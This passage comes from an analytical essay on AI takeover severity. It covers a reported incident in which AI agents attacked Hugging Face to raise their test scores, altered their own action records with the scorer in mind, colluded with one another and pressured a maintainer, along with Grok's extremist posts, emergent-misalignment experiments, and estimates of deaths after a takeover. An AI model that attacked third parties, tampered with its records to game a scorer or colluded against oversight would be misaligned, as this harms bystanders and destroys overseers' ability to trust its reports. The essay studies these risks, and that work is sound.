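Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists the agents' other reasons in a summary with the same title. Some wanted the solutions to particular exercises, and others wanted passwords or computing resources that the group could share. Agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, but they had the scorer in mind and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. There is no sign in his account that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face or its staff, who were incidental to the plan.

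At least one agent declined to take part in the attack because it considered the attack malicious. A reader quoted that agent in a comment under a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, and asked for its name so that people could honour it.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, found the agents' motives worrying despite the lack of malice. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that agents often helped one another when it did nothing for their own tasks. Some ended their own runs early to gather information for the group, and others pressed them to do it. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the simple test-cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and that agents might be able to run secretly inside an AI company within another six months. A reader replied that "rogue" might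 be the wrong word, since hiding information and influencing the evaluator are useful to a system trying very hard to finish a task.

The reader's description of the motive is probably right, but it isn't reassuring. Agents that attack a company for the sake of a test score, without holding a grudge against it, are behaving much as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would predict.

This evidence warrants caution. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, which they had to analyse largely with AI agents that were often unreliable. They inferred motives from what the agents under investigation wrote as they worked, and an agent's written reasons may not be its actual ones. METR now wants AI companies to routinely investigate the motives behind serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other such incidents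 across the major companies.

In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, the misbehaviour included pressuring a real software maintainer, someone who helps decide what goes into a shared program. The pressure was presumably meant to get something from the maintainer, so it looks more like a means to an end than malice.

### Hostile words from Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is almost the opposite case. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also wrote violent fantasies about a named person when some users asked it to. xAI apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions that had been live for about 16 hours. The new instructions encouraged Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered, including extremist ones.

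Grok sounded far more hostile than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it pursued no plan against anybody and stopped when xAI changed the instructions. The people its posts targeted had good reason to be upset. As evidence about what an AI would do with power, though, the posts mainly show that a few lines of instruction can bring out a vicious character the model had learned from people.

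So far, the most serious real-world action has come from systems that expressed hardly any ill will, while those with the most hostile language have done little. This supports the view that people would suffer as obstacles or bystanders. But there are only a handful of cases. The Hugging Face agents had a narrow task that ended within days, and they never had to decide what to do with a human population they no longer needed.

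### What human text does to indifference

Today's models are trained on human writing, which is full of people caring for each other and tormenting each other. Their goals may therefore be more likely to involve people than goals chosen at random, most of which would have nothing to do with people.

This makes some concern for people more likely, as Christiano argued, and the experiments modestly support his argument. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It gave bad answers in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it wasn't generally malicious without further training on bad examples. The effects of a little training on good examples also spread widely, just as the effects of training on bad ones did. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face made sacrifices for each other, though not for the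 company.

The same writing also makes cruelty more likely. A superintelligence that learned only from physics experiments would have to develop the concepts of revenge and humiliation before it could want either. A language model can already imitate villains, torturers and tyrants, and training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code can be enough to make it act like one. Macé and colleagues' theory of spite, which includes learning it by imitation, therefore seems more plausible for a language model than for an AI that had never read anything. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce both existential risk and s-risk.

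How a hostile persona would treat people depends on the stories it came from. Machines in fiction often exterminate humanity, but they also rule it, hunt it and keep it in cages. Betley's model wrote about enslaving people as well as killing them. An AI that acted out enslavement would keep its victims alive and cause years of suffering, where an indifferent AI might cause none. Nobody knows whether such a persona would persist in an AI capable of taking over. An AI that examined its own reasoning closely might drop the persona, or might decide that the persona was what it valued.

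It also seems to take only a small change to make a kind model cruel. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that began with the best behaviour worsened the most, though they caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. A model needs to know in detail what hurts people in order to avoid hurting them, and it could use the same knowledge to harm them. OpenAI exposed much the same weakness in 2019, when it accidentally reversed a model's reward.

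The influence of human writing may also fade. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for finishing long tasks, which favours whatever behaviour gets the task done, whether or not it resembles how characters in human writing behave. OpenAI describes the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as highly persistent. If future systems learn mainly from rewards of this kind, they may lose some of both the villainy and the kindness they picked up from human writing, and resemble the indifferent AI of the original argument more closely than today's chatbots do.

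## How severity is measured, and what experts estimate

Experiments on today's models can't show how many people an AI would kill after a takeover, or how long those people would take to die, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Most of the severity scales they use measure deaths or the loss of humanity's future, and few account for how long people suffer first.

### Scales of severity

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope, or how many people they affect, and intensity, or how badly they affect each person. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car, for example, is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension.

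The grid doesn't measure speed, but Bostrom also sorted existential risks by how they unfold. A "bang" is a fairly sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life, though it could be painless or agonising. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

Bostrom later revised the grid to cover outcomes in which people survive in misery. *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) describes a 2008 version in which an existential risk is terminal and affects later generations. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which covers both death and a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life. It also added a worse category, "hellish", in brackets at the edge of the grid.

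In the same paper, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Someone who followed only this rule would have no reason to prefer sudden extinction to extinction over twenty years, or either to permanent captivity.

In *The Precipice*, Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what remains afterwards. After extinction, nobody remains. After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but can never rebuild civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but can never escape a terrible form.

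Writers on s-risks measure suffering by how many beings suffer, how intensely and for how long. A simple version multiplies the number of people by the time each spends in severe pain. The table applies this version to four outcomes. It assumes that eight billion people each spend ten seconds dying in a sudden extinction, two months dying in a slow one, or 40 years in painful captivity.

| Outcome | Bostrom's 2013 grid | Ord's division | Person-years of severe suffering |
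|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Crushing, for all generations | Extinction | About 2,500 |
| Extinction over twenty years | Crushing, for all generations | Extinction | About 1.3 billion |
| Permanent disempowerment in comfort | Endurable for each person, but existential if humanity loses its potential | Dystopia, though a pleasant one | Almost none |
| Permanent captivity in pain | Crushing, and perhaps hellish | Dystopia | 320 billion in the first 40 years |

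Bostrom's and Ord's scales both group quick extinction with slow extinction, although the slow one involves about 500,000 times as much suffering. Ord's scale also groups comfort with captivity.

By this measure, captivity involves 240 times as much suffering as the slow extinction. A 1 in 240 chance of captivity would involve as much suffering, on average, as a slow extinction that was certain to happen. People who care mainly about suffering therefore can't ignore captivity just because it is unlikely.

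Even this captivity might not exceed past suffering by enough to count as an s-risk. Farms hold roughly 30 billion land animals at any time, which over 40 years is about 1.2 trillion animal-years. Not all of them suffer severely, and a captive person might suffer more than a hen. But the comparison shows why s-risk researchers worry more about new minds, which an AI could create in enormous numbers, than about the eight billion people already alive.

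### Going extinct and being extinct

Philosophers who study the ethics of extinction separate the possible harm of going extinct (the process of dying out) from that of being extinct (the state that follows). The difference is like that between dying and being dead.

Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short. Supporters of what philosophers call the equivalence view think extinction is bad only for these reasons. If an AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity died out 120 years later, supporters of this view would see nothing bad in the extinction.

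On the further-loss view, being extinct is also bad because it prevents everything people might have gone on to do or enjoy. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. Some philosophers who give great weight to the distant future estimate that at least 10⁵⁸ digital people could eventually live. That is more than 10⁴⁸ future people for each person alive today, so two months of starvation for eight billion people would barely change these philosophers' estimate of the total harm.

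A third group thinks human extinction would be better than survival, usually because life contains so much suffering or because people destroy nature. Almost all of them still oppose killing anyone to cause it.

On the equivalence view, how long and painful an extinction is matters most. Its supporters would consider twenty years of famine much worse than dying without noticing, and permanent captivity could be worse than either. They might see little wrong with comfortable disempowerment. People who emphasise further losses would think it nearly as bad as extinction if it closed off the same future. This disagreement helps explain why Greenblatt thinks the share of people who die should hardly change anyone's plans, while many others care about it a great deal.

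Knowing that humanity was ending could also add to the suffering. Mary Shelley described the despair of that knowledge in her 1826 novel *The Last Man*, whose narrator outlives everyone else in a global plague. The victims of Yudkowsky's hidden AI would not feel it because they would die without knowing, while people starving over several years would have time to understand what was happening.

People can also mean different things by "extinction." Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth. An AI might fit that definition, in which case it could kill every living person without making humanity extinct. Two people could therefore both promise to prevent extinction when only one of them means preventing the death of every human being.

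### Where forecasters, lawmakers and developers draw the line

Forecasts and laws need thresholds that people can check. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species* that researchers have no single definition of a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested a threshold of ten million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, which funds work on such risks, sets the threshold at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population.

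In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. An extinction spread evenly over twenty years would meet both definitions, since a quarter of humanity would die in the first five years. Permanent captivity would meet neither if the captives stayed alive.

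California and New York have set much lower thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York rewrote its act in 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amended text as final.

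The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a catastrophic risk in the same way as the Californian law. Two things must be true of it:

- An advanced AI model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or extortion.

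An earlier Californian draft that the California State Assembly analysed in committee had set the number of casualties at more than 100.

Neither definition depends on how long the harm lasts. Suffering counts only if it qualifies as serious injury, a term that neither law defines. If an AI imprisoned all of humanity but killed or seriously injured no more than 50 people, it would not reach the casualty threshold. Slow deaths are also hard to count, because they must arise from a single incident, and lawyers could argue about whether a two-year famine was one incident or many.

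Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These laws are meant to make companies disclose dangers early, so there is little need for the laws to rank what could happen to people after an AI takeover.

Developers' thresholds are higher than those in the laws but similar in kind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its tracked categories covered only risks whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's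 framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities but doesn't specify a number of deaths.

| Who uses the threshold | What counts | Does duration matter? | Does suffering matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Ten million deaths or $10 trillion | No | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A tenth of humanity dead, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Only as a five-year limit on the first | No |
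| California and New York | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | No | Only as serious injury |
| OpenAI in 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Only whether harm is immediate or irreversible | Only as grave injury |
| S-risk researchers | Suffering far beyond anything in history | Yes | Yes |

S-risk researchers measure severity by suffering, the only measure in the table that would clearly distinguish comfortable captivity from painful captivity. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can measure suffering as reliably as they can count deaths.

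### How many people would die after a takeover

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people alive today would die in expectation, and that extinction was about 25% likely. "In expectation" means on average over all the ways a takeover might go. His calculation has two parts:

- There is a 25% chance that everyone dies, which contributes 25 percentage points.
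- In the remaining 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which contributes 0.75 × 35, or about 26 points.

The total is about 51%, which he rounded to 50%. He built it from three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it causes extinction | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| An active wish to kill people or do something as bad to them | 8% | 4% | No separate figure |
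| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | No separate figure | 5% | 25% |

The extinction figures add up to 24%. Greenblatt didn't show how he reached 35% for the cases without extinction, but his figures roughly support it. They imply that in those cases industry kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover kills about 21%. Deliberate killing might add another 3%. If the three causes are independent, about 64% of people survive all of them (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97), so about 36% die.

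His figure for industrial expansion depends mostly on whether AIs would want to spare people. He gave an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to do so, and a 15% chance that this motive would fail to protect people. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. He raised this slightly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and of the chance that it causes something like extinction to perhaps 25%. He gave no new total, but the same method would put the chance of extinction at about a third and expected deaths at nearly 60% of humanity.

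Redwood Research's estimate of expected deaths includes some fates as bad as death, so it may count some people who are alive and suffering. The 25% estimate for extinction has a 300-year limit, so it covers anything from an attack that takes an afternoon to a decline that takes centuries.

The critic who compared takeovers with airliner accidents expects many more deaths. He gave a 29% chance that AI wipes out humanity or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He estimated that if AI did take over, about 89% of people would die on average.

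His 89% makes sense if a takeover happens only in the first two cases, whose combined chance is 37%. Extinction or near-extinction then accounts for 29/37, or 78%, of takeovers. If half of humanity dies on average in the other 22% of takeovers, that adds 11 points, for a total of 89%.

The calculation leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody. Suppose ten of the 63 percentage points are takeovers in which an AI wins without violence and then spares people. The chance of a takeover then rises to 47%, and expected deaths given a takeover fall from 89% to about 70%, even though the AI's methods haven't changed. His figure is therefore comparable with Greenblatt's only if both cover the same takeovers.

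In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that after a takeover, AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone than to keep people alive. They give no percentage, but their view conflicts sharply with Greenblatt's estimate that 75% of takeovers would not cause extinction.

In an earlier online discussion, by contrast, one participant thought several scenarios would each kill about one billion people. They included a world war with AI on both sides, a plague that an AI released to gain an advantage, and mass killing by an AI that already controlled some countries. For comparison, a war that killed the same fraction of people as the Second World War would now kill about 300 million. Another participant doubted that so many scenarios would end near a billion deaths, because in those he could imagine, the death toll was either in the millions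 or nearly everyone. The first participant admitted having little confidence in the figure.

### Why the estimates differ

Greenblatt's critics disagree with him most about whether an AI would have a small motive to spare people. One critic doubted that trade with other beings had even a 10% chance of saving people, and would put the chance for kindness at no more than about 25%. If we treat both figures as upper limits and assume they are independent, the chance of at least one motive is at most about a third, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. Using a third in his calculation raises the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity from 25% to about 70%. This disagreement could account for most of the gap between him and the pessimists.

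Greenblatt replied that kindness of the required strength was about 35% likely. He put the chance that trade would give AIs enough reason to spare people at about 75%, if they cared about such trade. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84%, close to his original figure. But 84% is too high because, as he agreed, the two are linked. If minds in general care little about weaker creatures, AIs are less likely to be kind and distant civilisations are less likely to pay for human survival.

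They also disagree about whether an AI would need to kill people to win. One commenter argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would benefit from releasing a deadly virus once it had enough robots, because survivors could launch missiles or build a rival AI. In the commenter's view, only an AI that became overwhelmingly powerful very quickly could safely leave people alone. Greenblatt considers such a sudden jump unlikely, and the commenter thought this undermined Greenblatt's optimism about how many people would survive.

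Greenblatt answered that an AI can often gain power gradually, and that mass killing would make its position less predictable. In *AI 2027*, for example, killing people earlier would have risked a stronger response, and when the AI did kill them, it made almost no difference to its chances. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%. He conceded that mass killing becomes more likely if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, because only one of them has to benefit from it.

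Another commenter worried that an AI might start a nuclear war, since it could survive the damage better than people could. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of humanity. In the 2022 famine models, a war between the United States and Russia kills far more, over five billion people. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that other modellers predict much less smoke and milder effects, so estimates can reasonably differ by billions of deaths.

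The critic with the 89% estimate also disputes the assumption that an AI would calculate carefully. He points out that when today's models defy people, they are often hallucinating or acting out a malicious character. He imagines an AI whose physics experiment overturns its understanding of the world and leaves it bent on killing everyone, even at great risk to itself. Greenblatt's argument that an AI would give up little by sparing people doesn't apply to such an AI. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a fairly coherent plan.

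He also expects few outcomes in the middle, mainly because people would fight back. There are other exceptions besides the Black Death and the Irish famine. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population. He also reports estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people. The critic's best reply is that neither disaster had an intelligent enemy killing the survivors, but an indifferent AI might have no reason to kill them either.

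Some of the difference between estimates is only a matter of definition. Someone who, unlike Greenblatt, counts every upload as a death could agree with him about everything an AI would do and still give a much higher estimate of deaths.

### What surveys ask

Surveys of researchers mostly cover the overall risk from AI, so they provide little evidence about what would follow a takeover. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

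In one question of that 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. The question combines the death of everyone with outcomes in which people survive, so a researcher who was thinking of sudden extinction and one who was thinking of humanity living on under AI control could both have answered 5%.

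In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, AI experts gave a median 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, gave about 2.1% and 0.4%. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that both thought an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time. Dividing one median by another is crude, though, and the tournament's catastrophes did not have to involve a takeover.

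Many experts may not have considered the argument for extinction in detail. When Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. More than three-quarters still agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but in agreeing they weren't judging whether an AI would kill people quickly.

Public polls are even less specific. In YouGov's 2025 polls, about four in ten Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. This doesn't show how likely they think that is, because people can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely.

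None of these surveys included questions about how long the harm would last or how much people would suffer. A survey could easily include them. Respondents could suppose that a misaligned AI has taken over, then estimate what share of humanity would be dead after a week, a year and twenty years, and how many of the survivors would rather be dead. The answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether experts who expect extinction expect it to be quick.

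### Published odds for prolonged suffering

Estimates for s-risks are rarer and cover narrower events. Kokotajlo's estimate of 1 in 30,000 covers only a catastrophic sign error, not spite, threats or experiments, so it isn't an estimate of the overall chance of an s-risk.

Greenblatt's 8% estimate for AIs that actively want to harm people is broader, but most of it concerns killing. He thinks if training left an AI with odd preferences about humans, the result could be somewhat worse than an empty universe, though probably much less bad than if an AI deliberately maximised suffering. He gives no figure for captivity in pain. He expects an AI that examined its own preferences to want something less specific than a particular fate for the people now alive, which would make such captivity less likely.

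A fair comparison with extinction would require adding up all the ways survivors might suffer, including forced labour, painful experiments and badly run shelters. Nobody has published such a total with much evidence behind it.

### Should warnings stress suffering or extinction?

One essay on public persuasion argues that people who warn about AI should talk more about suffering, while acknowledging that suffering is less likely than extinction. Warnings that AI could kill everyone have not persuaded companies or governments to stop. The essay argues that leaders have grown used to threats of this size from nuclear weapons and climate change. It suggests that interviewers who ask AI executives for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to a catastrophe, should also ask for their "P(suffering)".

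His historical example is the fear of hell. Medieval nobles knew they would die, but it was the thought of endless torment that led them to pay for cathedrals and monasteries. He adds that leaders who are warned about a deadly technology may see it as a powerful weapon and want to build it before their rivals do. They would be less inclined to want a machine that might keep their own children in pain.

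He also believes that a focus on suffering could produce clearer rules. Regulators could prohibit AI systems that use threats, pain or fear to control people. They could then act when a system made a threat, without first settling how likely extinction is. Animal welfare and human rights groups might also support such rules. But the rules would not stop an AI that behaved kindly until it could kill everyone, the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

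Readers of the essay were not convinced. One doubted that warnings like "you and all your children and grandchildren might die" fail because they sound too mild. The reader also said that s-risks are even more speculative than extinction, and that comparing them to hell would make it easier to dismiss the whole subject as religion in scientific language.

The author replied that a religious comparison might help with the Trump administration. He recalled that when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that AI might kill everyone, listeners thought he meant job losses. In the author's experience, people pay more attention to data centres' water use. His critic answered that water use is measurable and already happening, and that many people who regard climate change as an extinction risk have acted on it. The author objected that the resulting protest movements put off Republicans,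 whose support he considered essential.

Neither tested a message on anyone. An experiment could randomly assign people to read about a quick extinction, a slow one or lasting captivity, then measure which policies they supported and how much they trusted the speaker. Politicians might respond differently from the public, so a message's success in an ordinary poll would not settle the argument.

Frightening people about suffering can also hurt them. Someone who comes to believe that an AI will probably torture them may start to see death as an escape, and the published estimates don't support that belief. Campaigners who mention these outcomes could reduce the danger by saying that most forecasters consider them much less likely than death, and that nobody has a reliable figure for either.
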